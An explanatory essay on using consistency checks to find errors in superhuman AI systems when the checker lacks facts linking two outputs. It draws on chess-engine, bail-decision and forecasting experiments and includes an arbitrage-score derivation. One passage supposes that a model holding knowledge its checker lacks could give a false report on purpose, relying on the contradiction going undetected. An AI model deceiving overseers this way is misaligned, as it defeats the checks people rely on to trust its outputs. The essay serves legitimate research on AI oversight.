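# Consistency checks on superhuman AI systems when the checker lacks the facts that link two outputs

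## Consistency checks and the background facts they rely on

A consistency check compares a system's outputs on related inputs and reports an error when the outputs cannot all be right. Researchers use these checks on AI systems whose individual answers nobody can grade. Superhuman systems, which perform a given task better than any human, are the obvious case. The best chess engines judge positions more accurately than any grandmaster, so no person can tell from a single judgment that it is wrong. The checker, the person or system that runs the check, can still notice when two judgments contradict each other. But a checker can recognize some contradictions only by knowing a further fact that connects the two outputs, and a system that has information its checker lacks may produce such contradictions without anyone noticing.

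*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) uses the example of a family's holidays. The Smiths always go somewhere tropical in winter, and they also ski every winter. Both statements can be true, because a family with enough money can do both. They become incompatible if the Smiths take only one holiday a year. This also assumes that the tropics have almost no ski slopes and that the Smiths don't live beside one, but people fill in such assumptions without noticing. A linking fact is a fact, like the one-holiday policy, that makes two otherwise compatible outputs incompatible.

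### The general form of a check

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wrote down the general form. Take a model $f$ and some inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Each input has a true answer $y_i$, which exists but which nobody knows. The checker picks a relation $P$ among inputs and a relation $Q$ among answers, such that whenever $P$ holds of the inputs, $Q$ must hold of the true answers. The model is consistent with respect to $P$ and $Q$ if, for all inputs,

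$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

If every output were right, the outputs would be the true answers, which satisfy $Q$. So if the outputs violate $Q$, at least one of them is wrong. The violation alone doesn't identify which one, and they may all be wrong.

Their example, written three years before the tournament, is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two probabilities is wrong, and the checker can establish this without judging how good Argentina's team is.

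Software engineers already used a form of consistency checking called metamorphic testing. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) describes it as starting from relations that must hold among several inputs and their expected outputs. A program that breaks one of these relations must be faulty, even if no one can say what any single output should have been. Fluri and colleagues count their method as an instance of metamorphic testing, but they apply it where humans cannot determine the right answer, not just where doing so is difficult.

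The checker has to recognise that $P$ holds of these particular inputs and know that $P$ implies $Q$. In the World Cup case, $P$ is "the event in the first question cannot happen without the event in the second", and recognising it takes knowledge of how the tournament works. $Q$ is "the second probability is at least as high as the first", and getting from $P$ to $Q$ takes a little probability theory. Somebody who had never heard of a group stage would think the two questions were unrelated and accept the answers of 50% and 40%. Testers of ordinary software depend on their knowledge in the same way. According to *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), people currently choose the relations by hand, which takes a deep understanding of the program and its problem domain.

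### Contradictions that need a linking fact

Two outputs $A$ and $B$ form a knowledge-dependent inconsistency when they look compatible to someone who doesn't know a linking fact $K$, but $K$ is true and $A$, $B$ and $K$ cannot all be true. *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) gives a similar definition for contradictions in text, in which neither statement rules out the other by itself, but one of them together with background knowledge does.

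Gokul and colleagues add the useful condition that $K$ should not contradict $A$ or $B$ alone. If $K$ refuted $A$ alone, the checker could mark $A$ wrong without using $B$. Their formula uses an exclusive "or", which literally means that exactly one of the two statements is true. Their wording, "mutually exclusive", is safer, since the Smiths might neither ski nor go to the tropics.

The words "as far as someone without $K$ can tell" are there because some linking facts could not have been false. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) gives a strict definition, under which two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. If $K$ is a theorem of arithmetic, no possible world makes it false, so $A$ and $B$ contradict each other under this definition even before anyone has proved $K$. What matters here is that a checker without the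 proof still can't see the contradiction.

Linking facts come in four kinds:

- A rule of the domain. A chess engine rates one position as winning and the same position, turned by 90 degrees, as drawn. The ratings conflict for anyone who knows that orientation makes no difference once the position has no pawns and no castling.
- An empirical fact. A model that runs a laboratory reports that a culture stayed at 50°C all night and that the bacteria in it were alive in the morning. The reports conflict if that species dies above 45°C, and somebody has to have measured that.
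- An identity, where two descriptions pick out one thing. A model calls Londres pretty and London ugly.
- A consequence of known facts that takes more reasoning than the checker can do. A model promises that a university can fit its exams into four days and that no student will have two exams at once. The enrolment list may make this impossible, and the checker may have the list, but working through the combinations by hand could take years.

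The London example comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. His character Pierre grows up in France hearing that Londres is a beautiful city, then moves to a drab part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and never finds out that the two names refer to the same place. Even brilliance at logic wouldn't help him, because he "lacks information, not logical acumen", as Kripke puts it in a passage that Lewis (1981) quotes at length in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*. Lewis then describes a world in which everything Pierre believes is true. In that world, somebody beautified Bristol and renamed it after a Sir Ogdred Londer, the French called it Londres, and London fell into decay. Nothing Pierre has seen or heard rules this out. A checker who doesn't know that names in two outputs refer to the same thing is in the same position, because there is a complete story in which both outputs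 are right.

Detecting one contradiction can require several kinds of link. Suppose one sentence gives Mozart's birthplace as Salzburg and another gives it as Vienna. Ritter and colleagues point out that a system needs three facts to flag this: both sentences are about the same Mozart, a person has only one birthplace, and Salzburg and Vienna are incompatible locations.

When reasoning links two outputs, checkers differ greatly in how long a chain they can follow. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test in which language models received contradictory statements about the relations between objects on a fictional map. Outside knowledge could not help, and the prompt contained everything needed to find the contradiction. Over 380 samples, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini recognised the contradiction in 98.95% of cases and its older GPT-4o in 15%.

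The evidence on how difficulty grows with the number of steps is less clear. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models passages that disagreed and asked for the correct answer. They call a conflict explicit if it takes at most one inferential step and implicit if it takes two or more. On conflicts they class as inferential, where the disagreement lies in a chain of reasoning, the best model scored 44.3%, which they attribute to the difficulty of multi-step reasoning. But they classify only 25.4% of those conflicts as implicit, compared with 93.5% of conflicts about dates and timing, on which the best model scored 68.0%. So the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. The models were also from 2025, and they had to resolve conflicts, which is harder than noticing them.

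Even a checker who has the linking fact must think to compare it with the right two outputs. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) uses three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two of them can be true together, but all three cannot, so a checker who compares claims two at a time misses the contradiction. Checking three at a time quickly becomes much more work, since twenty documents make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

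People seem to find such triples hard to spot even when they can see all three parts, though the one measurement at hand is unreliable. Gokul and colleagues had two expert annotators look for contradictions in generated documents. The annotators found 84 of 100 direct contradictions but only 17 of 40 that depended on a third document, which they were also shown. But a language model wrote the material, and some of it is poor. In one published sample, the first two documents are word-for-word identical, so no third document could make them contradict each other. The researchers rechecked the 16 direct contradictions that the annotators missed and found them genuine. They report no such review of the 23 missed three-document cases, so an unknown share of those may have contained no contradiction.

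### Who has the linking fact

There are four cases: only the checker has the linking fact, only the model has it, both have it, or neither does. Here, a model "has" a fact if it can use that fact to produce its answers. The bacteria from the laboratory example can illustrate all four cases.

If the checker and the model both know that the species dies above 45°C, the checker catches the contradiction, and the model had the information it needed to avoid it. The cause is probably mundane, such as randomness in the model's output or the model answering the two questions separately. If only the checker knows the fact, it still catches the contradiction, but the model's ignorance is enough to explain it.

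If only the model has the fact that links two contradictory reports, the checker accepts both. The model may have failed to use the fact, as people often do, or it may have given a false report on purpose, relying on the checker to miss the contradiction. Deliberate concealment is possible only in this case, because a checker that had the fact could see the contradiction, and the model can't be hiding a contradiction if it lacks the fact needed to detect it.

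If neither the model nor the checker has the fact, the checker again accepts both reports, and the contradiction is an honest error that nobody has discovered yet. The model might still be lying about the temperature for some other reason, but it can't have been counting on this conflict going unnoticed. Once somebody measures how much heat the species can survive, anyone who kept the two reports can catch the error.

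The checker cannot tell these last two cases apart from each other or from a pair of reports with nothing wrong in them, because all three appear to pass. Which case a pair falls into also depends on the checker, since a microbiologist might immediately catch a problem that a software engineer missed.

### Soundness and completeness

A check is sound if it never reports an inconsistency between outputs that can all be right. It is complete if it reports every real inconsistency. Fluri and colleagues chose soundness over completeness. They mostly use rules that hold without exception, and accept that they will find fewer errors.

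One violation of a sound check proves an error, by the argument from $P$ and $Q$, but no number of passes proves that there are no errors. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question perfectly satisfies three of the four rules in the forecasting tests of Fluri and colleagues, even though its answers carry no information about the events. Its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%, it gives every paraphrase of a question the same number, and both sides of Bayes' rule, $\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$, equal 0.25. Passes also cover only the inputs that the checker tried and the relations that the checker knew about.

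*Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) makes the same point about ordinary software, where a program with no violations may still be faulty. The paper is more cautious about violations, which it takes to indicate a fault only with "high probability". This caution is reasonable because the person who wrote the relation may have got it wrong. The proof depends on the checker being right that $P$ holds and implies $Q$.

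Missing facts therefore cause false alarms as well as missed contradictions. Ritter and colleagues searched text from 117 million web pages for sentences that seemed to contradict each other, and found to their surprise that most of the pairs were consistent. For example, one page would place Mozart's birth in Salzburg and another in Austria, which a program would flag as a conflict if it had no data on where Salzburg is. De Marneffe and colleagues mention two very different moon diameters, which seem to conflict until the reader learns that one is for Pluto's moon and the other is for Titan. Fluri and colleagues concede that their own tests may have a similar problem, because some of their paraphrases may have described slightly different events even though they checked them by hand.

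Missed contradictions are much harder to count than false alarms, which come to light when somebody looks into them. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from news reports, Wikipedia and similar sources, and classed 13% as depending on world knowledge. But a pair could enter the collection only if somebody had noticed the conflict, so the 13% leaves out every contradiction whose linking fact the collectors didn't know.

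A checker can catch more inconsistencies by loosening its standard. De Marneffe and colleagues, for example, count two sentences as contradictory if they are very unlikely to be true together. Under that rule, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although *Semantic Commit* (2025) notes that both can be true if there were two boats. Fluri and colleagues expect that checkers may have to loosen their rules as models improve and errors become rarer, with humans or trustworthy models then vetting the flagged cases. Those vetters will need the relevant background facts, such as whether there was a second boat.

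## The view that simple rules are enough

Some consistency checks need little background knowledge. A beginner at chess can't find the best move in a difficult position, but she can learn in a minute that rotating the board doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling. If an engine rates the two positions differently, she has caught a mistake, even though the engine would beat her every time. On the most optimistic view of consistency checks, a checker doesn't need a superhuman system's knowledge, because a few rules that everybody knows will expose its errors.

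The argument relies on the difference between knowing rules and knowing what follows from them. Chess engines are far better than people at working out what follows from the rules of chess, but people know the rules perfectly because they invented them. Other fields have easy rules too. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a program that labels the sentiment of a text. People don't need a theory of sentiment to know that replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the label. One such rule yields a test for every sentence anyone can write, so the checker will run out of computing time long before it runs out of tests.

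Fluri and colleagues supply most of the evidence for this view, though they only partly hold it. They conclude that consistency tests are a reliable way to find failures in superhuman models, but they warn against completely trusting a future model that passes simple checks.

### Four rules that amateurs know

They mainly studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Leela scores each position from −1 to 1 for the player whose turn it is, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. They tested these scores against four rules.

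- Forced move. Sometimes a player has only one legal move, for example when the king is in check and has a single square to go to. A player without a choice can't affect the result, so the position is worth the same before and after the move. The checker has to be able to list the legal moves.
- Board transformation. Orientation matters in chess only because pawns move in one direction and because castling requires the king and rook to stand on their original squares. Without pawns and castling, the checker can rotate the board by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or reflect it in four ways, and the value stays the same.
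- Position mirroring. White takes over Black's setup and Black takes over White's, and the turn passes to the other colour. The checker has to know that the rules treat the two colours alike. Unlike the board transformation, this works in any position.
- Recommended move. Leela's score is an estimate of the result if both sides play their best moves. If the players make the move that Leela itself considers best, the estimate should therefore hardly change. Here the checker needs a fact about engines, namely what the score means.

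The recommended-move rule is slightly looser than the other three. Uncertainty about the result shrinks as a game goes on, so even a good engine's score drifts a little from move to move, and Fluri and colleagues don't count small drifts as failures. A large drop still proves that the first score was too high, the second was too low, or the move wasn't the best one.

### How often Leela broke the rules

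For three of the checks, the researchers took 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. The board-transformation check used positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 artificial ones in which both sides had the same four pieces. Leela searched 400 nodes, or positions in its tree of continuations, before giving each score. The table shows how often the two scores differed by more than a given amount.

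| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

A difference of 0.05 is minor, but 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win, and once the difference exceeds 1, the two scores must favour opposite players. Three of the checks found a few such cases. The percentages are tiny, but 0.09% of 200,000 is about 180 positions for which a superhuman engine gave at least one badly wrong score.

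The first row overstates Leela's trouble with rotated boards compared with the other rows. The researchers made seven transformed versions of each artificial position and recorded the largest difference, so Leela had seven chances to fail instead of the one it had in the other checks. The artificial positions also look unlike anything in a normal game.

The other three checks don't have this second weakness, and one of the failures they found could have lost a real game. In a position from master play, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate, and anyone could detect it by comparing the two percentages.

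### More search, fewer failures

Engines get stronger when they search more, and Leela also got more consistent. On recommended moves, increasing the search from 400 nodes to 3,200 cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. With a single node, when Leela's network evaluates the position only once, the two evaluations being compared differed by more than 0.5 in 3.2% of positions. With 3,200 nodes, they differed by that much in fewer than 0.01%, and never by more than 0.75. A checker who samples positions at random therefore has to test many more of them as the engine improves, but doesn't need to know more about chess.

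Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish 15.1, which searches by a different method. It can judge positions with a neural network or with a classical formula that human experts wrote. The researchers gave each version enough search to draw level with Leela in matches, which took about 81,000 nodes for the network and 4.1 million for the formula. They then ran the formula again with only 81,000 nodes. These are the shares of positions on which Stockfish's scores differed by more than 0.5:

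| Check | Network, 81,000 nodes | Formula, 4.1 million nodes | Formula, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |
| Recommended move | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Position mirroring | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Forced move | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The first two versions play equally well, yet one fails two to five times as often as the other, so consistency doesn't simply measure strength. The formula lost its advantage once it had no more search than the network, which Fluri and colleagues take as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation. The Stockfish figures aren't comparable with Leela's. Stockfish gives a full winning score to any position it rates as sufficiently won, while Leela gives that score only for a forced checkmate, which exaggerates Stockfish's differences.

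In an online discussion of the paper, an avid chess player argued that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman with so little search, as these experiments assume. The researchers replied that they estimated a 2021 version's rating on the human scale at roughly 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000. No human has reached 3000. The researchers added that contributors to Leela thought recent versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. The critic then conceded that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of nodes.

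That settled the question of strength, but not the critic's other point. On the critic's computer, Leela found the winning rook move in both versions of one mirrored position after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. If a few seconds of search remove the contradiction, it is less clear that the check has found anything important.

### Bug or feature?

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) develop this objection much further in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, concluding that such checks are not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish. They first repeated an earlier experiment in which Stockfish had often given different scores to equivalent positions, and they got the same result. But that experiment had used a search depth of 10, or five moves ahead for each side, which all four titled players they interviewed considered too shallow for any purpose.

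Greater depth alone didn't help on the original positions, which included random arrangements, endgames and checkmate problems, but it helped a lot on positions from real games. Martin and colleagues took 21,000 of these from the website Lichess and searched them to depth 20. One symmetry check failed 3.4% of the time on average across the tolerances they tried, and almost never when the tolerance exceeded 0.3 pawns. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the disagreement always disappeared after some depth and didn't return for as long as they let the engine run.

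Martin and colleagues also found out why the scores differ. Stockfish saves time through alpha–beta pruning. Once it has found a move that guarantees a certain result, it abandons any alternative as soon as a single reply shows that alternative to be worse. How much it abandons depends on the order in which it examines moves, and transforming the board changes that order. To test this explanation, they altered the code so that Stockfish examined corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At depth 10, this removed 95% of the disagreements on random positions and about two thirds of those on positions from real games. At depth 20, it removed at most about 10%, though it brought around half of them below 0.4 pawns. In the random positions, every remaining difference of a hundred or more arose because the engine found a forced checkmate on one board and missed it on the other.

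Martin and colleagues call this behaviour a feature. A patch could make the move order the same on both boards, but it would slow the engine down without making it play better.

This is a fair answer to a programmer who wants to know whether the code has a bug worth fixing. But someone who relies on the engine's score wants to know whether it is right, and two different scores for equivalent positions can't both be right, whatever caused the difference. Martin and colleagues give an example from a Magnus Carlsen game. At depth 20, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns, a slight advantage. On the mirrored board, it put the same side ahead by 2.17 pawns, a decisive advantage. The scores agreed beyond depth 25, but at least one of the depth-20 scores was wrong, and a user who stopped there could not have detected the error without the second board.

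Agreement at great depth can mean that the engine has corrected itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that Leela's full engine, given enough search time, solves chess puzzles that its network gets wrong. But Martin and colleagues' explanation also allows the two scores to agree when both are wrong. In their account, the scores converge because the two searches end up covering much the same continuations. If the engine misjudges the positions at the end of those continuations, it will probably do so on both boards and still pass the check.

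### Searching for failures on purpose

As random sampling finds fewer failures, a checker can search for them deliberately. Fluri and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by imitating evolution. They started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when they rotated the board 180 degrees. The algorithm made new boards by swapping pieces between two of the highest-scoring boards and then making a random change, such as changing one piece's square or whose turn it was. It repeated this for up to 20 generations, then started again with new boards until it had examined 50,000.

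With Leela at 1,600 nodes, a random search found differences above 0.75 on 0.01% of boards. A genetic search of the same size found them on 0.09% in its first run, and on 0.2% and 0.08% in two further runs. The genetic search found differences above 0.05 less often than the random search did, 8.9% against 15.0%, because it concentrated on positions where Leela fails badly.

This search supports the optimistic view because it required a great many evaluations but no chess knowledge beyond the rotation rule and no access to Leela's inner workings. A checker can apparently find rarer failures by using more computing power, at least in a system as strong as Leela. But Fluri and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone will be able to detect the important inconsistencies efficiently in the long run.

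### Later tests of game players

Language models also fail the rotated-board check. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score chess positions in hundredths of a pawn. None was close to superhuman at this, and even the best differed from Stockfish by more than three pawns on average. At most 10.6% of 500 rotated pairs received scores within three pawns of each other. The models often declared the rotated board illegal, and in 818 answers they claimed that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. The failures seem to reflect trouble reading the board's text notation more than bad chess judgement.

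One of Hu and colleagues' results does favour simple rules. On the tests other than rotation, the ranking of the six models by consistency matched their ranking by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two swapped places. This suggests that a checker could have ranked the models nearly as well without an engine. However, some of the consistency tests themselves relied on Stockfish. One compared changes in a model's scores with changes in Stockfish's. In another, 349 of the 500 left–right mirrored pairs had an original position with castling rights that the mirrored one couldn't have. The rule didn't strictly apply to those pairs, so the researchers used Stockfish to confirm that the two positions were about equal.

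*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compares moves instead of scores. It tested a language model that had learned a small board game by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If two boards are rotations or reflections of each other, a player that uses the symmetry should choose corresponding moves on both. The trained model fell far short of this.

Comparing moves, unlike comparing scores, can raise false alarms, because a player with two equally good moves can choose one on the first board and the other on the second without making a mistake. The study therefore also reports results for only the boards with a single best move. It can identify those boards because the game has only 5,478 states and a computer can solve it completely. For most chess positions, nobody knows whether there is a single best move, so a checker who compared moves would either raise false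 alarms or need the knowledge that consistency checks are meant to replace.

### The same approach in law

Fluri and colleagues also tested models on legal decisions, where people can't grade the answers because they disagree about what is right. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to release suspects on bail. The researchers wrote ten variants of the records of each of 1,560 real suspects, five with a worse criminal record and five with a better one. They changed the current charge, the number of earlier crimes or the number of juvenile charges, and kept the suspect's age and sex the same.

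The rule was that a worse record must not help a suspect, which is a principle of fairness rather than a fact about the world. Earlier studies had asked whether a suspect would reoffend. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because they thought it unlikely but possible that beyond some number of crimes, another one makes reoffending less probable. Apart from the suspect's age and sex, the model saw only the charge and a few counts of past offences, so a longer record couldn't contain any detail in the suspect's favour.

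The model broke the rule in 78 of the 1,560 cases, or 5%. The paper's main text describes these as cases where a worse record overturned a refusal of bail, but the appendix shows that only three went from an outright "no" to an outright "yes", and seven went from "yes" to "no". The model could also answer that it was undecided, and the researchers counted a move from "no" to "undecided" as a violation. At a different sampling setting, the total fell to 21. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to the small number of facts in each case, which makes it easy for a model to follow a simple and mostly consistent rule, though such a rule can still be a bad one.

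In the other experiment, the researchers trained a smaller language model to predict whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They reworded one fact in each case description and checked whether the prediction changed. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction flipped only where it had originally been close to 50%. They then read the model's internal weights to find the fact to which it gave the most weight. Rewording that fact flipped half of the "no violation" predictions and 7% of the "violation" predictions. As with the genetic search, the checker found more failures without learning anything new about the subject, but this method required access to the model's internals.

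Rewording legal facts is less safe than rotating a chessboard. In one example from Fluri and colleagues, the original says that a man sold several plots of land for a total of 1,200 leva between 2012 and 2014. One paraphrase says that he sold them "collectively", which could mean a single sale. The difference probably doesn't matter here, but deciding which differences matter to a court is a lawyer's job, so applying even this simple rule can require expert knowledge.

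### Links that amateurs don't know

Apart from such slips, all of these tests used links that an amateur knows or would accept at once. Their failure rates therefore include only the contradictions that such links can reveal, and don't show how many more an expert would have found.

Chess does have links that only stronger players see. For example, White might have an ending with only kings and pawns that is won if it is Black's turn. A strong player may notice that White's king can return to its square in three moves, while Black's king only has room to step away and back in two. This manoeuvre, called triangulation, lets White reach the same position with Black to move, so White wins whichever side moves first. An engine that rated the position as won with Black to move and drawn with White to move would be contradicting itself, but a beginner would see no reason for the two ratings to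 agree.

There is a reply to this on behalf of simple rules, although Fluri and colleagues don't make it. Let $V(p)$ be the true value of position $p$ for the player to move, and let $p_m$ be the position after the legal move $m$. As long as the game isn't over,

$$V(p) = \max_m \bigl(-V(p_m)\bigr).$$

Under this equation, a position is worth as much as the best position the player can reach from it in one move, with the sign reversed because the turn passes to the opponent. Any amateur can understand this, and in principle it is the only rule a checker needs. If an engine's scores satisfied the equation in every position and were correct whenever a game had ended, they would be correct everywhere, because one could work backwards from the final positions one move at a time. The draw rules make every game finite, provided the description of a position includes the history that those rules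 refer to. So if an expert can see a contradiction in an engine's scores, the scores must also break a rule that an amateur can understand somewhere.

The amateur still has to find the inconsistency, and chess has far too many positions to check them all. The recommended-move check tests the equation only along the line that the engine prefers. An engine that wrongly scores the pawn ending as drawn may never recommend the triangulating moves, so the check may never reach the position that would expose the error. Tolerances can also hide errors. The manoeuvre takes five single moves, three by White and two by Black, so if the checker ignores differences of up to 0.05 per move, the scores can drift by 0.25 without a report.

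Outside games, a checker might miss a conflict even with unlimited time. The value of a chess position follows entirely from the rules, so a checker who knows the rules could work out every linking fact given enough time. But a model that advises on bail might recommend releasing a suspect and, in a separate answer, classify the charge under a section of the criminal code for which a recent statute forbids bail. A checker who hadn't read the statute couldn't find that conflict, however long they reasoned about fairness or wording.

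## The view that the checker misses the contradictions that matter most

People would consult a superhuman forecaster because its forecasts draw on connections that people don't know about, such as how a drought in one country will shut down factories in another. A checker that lacks those connections can't test forecasts against them, so its checks are weakest where people rely on the system most. On this pessimistic view, simple rules will catch the obvious mistakes but miss the most damaging contradictions.

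Fluri and colleagues hold part of this view. They doubt that anyone can find the important inconsistencies efficiently, and they concede that finding no bugs doesn't mean there are none. They also note that a computer with unlimited time could find any inconsistency that is quick to verify once found. But unlimited time doesn't help when, as with the bail statute, the checker lacks a fact that no computation can supply.

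They don't claim that the missed contradictions matter more than the ones their checks catch. That claim is an inference, though a plausible one. Developers will presumably fix the contradictions that the checks reveal, so after enough rounds of repair, most of those left will be kinds the checks can't reveal. Users are also more likely to catch an error themselves if it conflicts with something everybody knows.

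On the other hand, a check based on one of the simplest rules in chess exposed a blunder by Leela that would have lost a real game, so some contradictions that amateurs can see do matter. The pessimistic view is more plausible in fields like economics or medicine where, unlike in chess, a system could be superhuman because it has facts that people lack.

### A score based on betting

The arbitrage score, from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), can make the claim that ignorance hides contradictions exact. The score is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee if the forecaster had to accept bets at its own odds. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. Someone could bet against both parties at those odds and make money whoever won.

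The forecaster acts as a bookmaker. A bookmaker who never changed the prices would lose an unlimited amount on any inconsistency, because the bettor could keep repeating the same bets. Paleka and colleagues therefore let the price move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of an event from the forecast $F$ to $p$ receives $\ln p - \ln F$ dollars if the event happens and $\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-F)$ dollars if it doesn't. For example, a bettor who moves a price from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 18 cents if the event happens and loses 22 cents if it doesn't.

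Now take $n$ yes-or-no questions with forecasts $F_1, \dots, F_n$. An outcome $\omega$ is a complete list of answers to them, and $\Omega$ is the set of outcomes that the checker thinks possible. The arbitrage score is

$$V_\Omega = \max_{p} \, \min_{\omega \in \Omega} \, \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(p_i, \omega), \qquad g_i(p_i, \omega) = \begin{cases} \ln p_i - \ln F_i & \text{if the answer to } i \text{ is yes} \\ \ln(1-p_i) - \ln(1-F_i) & \text{if it is no.} \end{cases}$$

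The sum is the bettor's total profit for one choice of prices and one outcome. The minimum gives the profit under the outcome that is worst for the bettor, and the maximum gives the highest such worst-case profit across all choices of prices. The score is never negative, because a bettor who leaves every price unchanged breaks even.

The checker's knowledge of how outputs are linked affects the check only through the set of outcomes $\Omega$. If the checker knows that two parties can't both win, it excludes the outcome in which they do. Otherwise that outcome stays in $\Omega$, and the checker can't treat betting against both parties as safe.

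### Ignorance can only lower the score

Paleka and colleagues don't discuss what happens to the score when the checker lacks a fact, but the answer follows from their definition. Let $\Omega_K$ be the set of outcomes that the checker would think possible if it learned a true fact $K$. Learning a fact can rule outcomes out but can't bring any back, so $\Omega_K$ is contained in $\Omega$. For any fixed prices, the worst outcome in the larger set is at least as bad for the bettor as the worst one in the smaller set:

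$$\min_{\omega \in \Omega} \sum_i g_i(p_i, \omega) \;\le\; \min_{\omega \in \Omega_K} \sum_i g_i(p_i, \omega).$$

Since this holds for all prices, it also holds when the bettor chooses the best prices in each case. Therefore $V_\Omega \le V_{\Omega_K}$, which means that not knowing $K$ can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

In the extreme case, a checker knows no links and treats every combination of answers as possible. Whatever bets the bettor places, some outcome makes them all lose. The bettor's best choice is therefore not to bet, so every forecaster gets a perfect score of 0, however absurd its forecasts.

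At the other extreme, the checker knows how every question will turn out. The bettor then moves each price all the way to the truth, and the score becomes

$$V = -\sum_i \ln(\text{the probability that the forecaster gave to the true answer}).$$

This is the logarithmic score, a standard measure of a forecaster's accuracy. So as the checker learns more, a consistency test gradually becomes an accuracy test. A high score when the checker knows the outcomes doesn't prove that the forecaster contradicted itself, because even a sensible forecast of 60% gets a penalty. The facts that are useful for a consistency check link questions without settling any of them.

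### A plant closure

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a steelworks will close for good before January (event $A$) and a 30% chance that its country will produce less than 5 million tonnes of steel next year (event $B$). The country's other plants can produce only 4 million tonnes between them, and nobody can build a new one in time. If the steelworks closes, output must therefore fall below 5 million tonnes, so $A$ implies $B$ and can't be more probable than $B$. A checker that doesn't know these facts will miss the contradiction, because as far as it knows, other plants could make up for the loss.

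A checker without this fact allows all four combinations of answers, so the score is 0. A checker with the fact rules out the combination in which the steelworks closes and output stays up. The bettor's total profit is then

$$\ln\frac{p_A\, p_B}{0.6 \times 0.3} \;\text{ if both events happen,} \qquad \ln\frac{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}{0.4 \times 0.7} \;\text{ if neither does.}$$

For any given sum of the two prices, both profits are largest when the prices are equal, so the bettor should move both to the same value $p$. Raising $p$ increases the first profit and reduces the second, and the guarantee is best where they are equal, at $p \approx 0.445$. The bettor has then lowered the price of $A$ and raised the price of $B$. If output falls although the steelworks stays open, both bets win, so that outcome doesn't reduce the guarantee. The score is

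$$V = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.3} + \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.7}\right) \approx 0.095.$$

Paleka and colleagues derive this expression for two questions that mean the same thing, and it also gives 0.095 for their example forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4. It applies to the one-way implication here because the extra outcome favors the bettor.

Forecasts fail a check if they score 0.01 or more, which is about what a forecaster gets for giving the two parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. A checker that has the capacity figure would therefore give the steel forecasts a score more than nine times the failure threshold, while a checker without it would give them a perfect score.

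### When the checker only suspects a link

A checker might have heard that the other plants are small without knowing their exact capacity. The arbitrage score doesn't help in this case, because if the checker thinks there is even a slight chance that the steelworks closes and output stays up, that outcome belongs in $\Omega$, and the guaranteed profit drops from 0.095 to 0.

The checker can still use its suspicion in another way. Suppose it gives probability $q$ to the claim that $A$ implies $B$. If the claim is true, $A$ can't happen without $B$, so the probability of $A$ without $B$ is at most $1-q$. This limits how far apart the two forecasts can be:

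$$F(A) - F(B) = \Pr(A \text{ without } B) - \Pr(B \text{ without } A) \le 1 - q.$$

The steel forecasts are 0.3 apart, so the checker can object only if $q$, its probability that the other plants can't fill the gap, is above 0.7. If $q$ is 0.6, it has to accept the forecasts.

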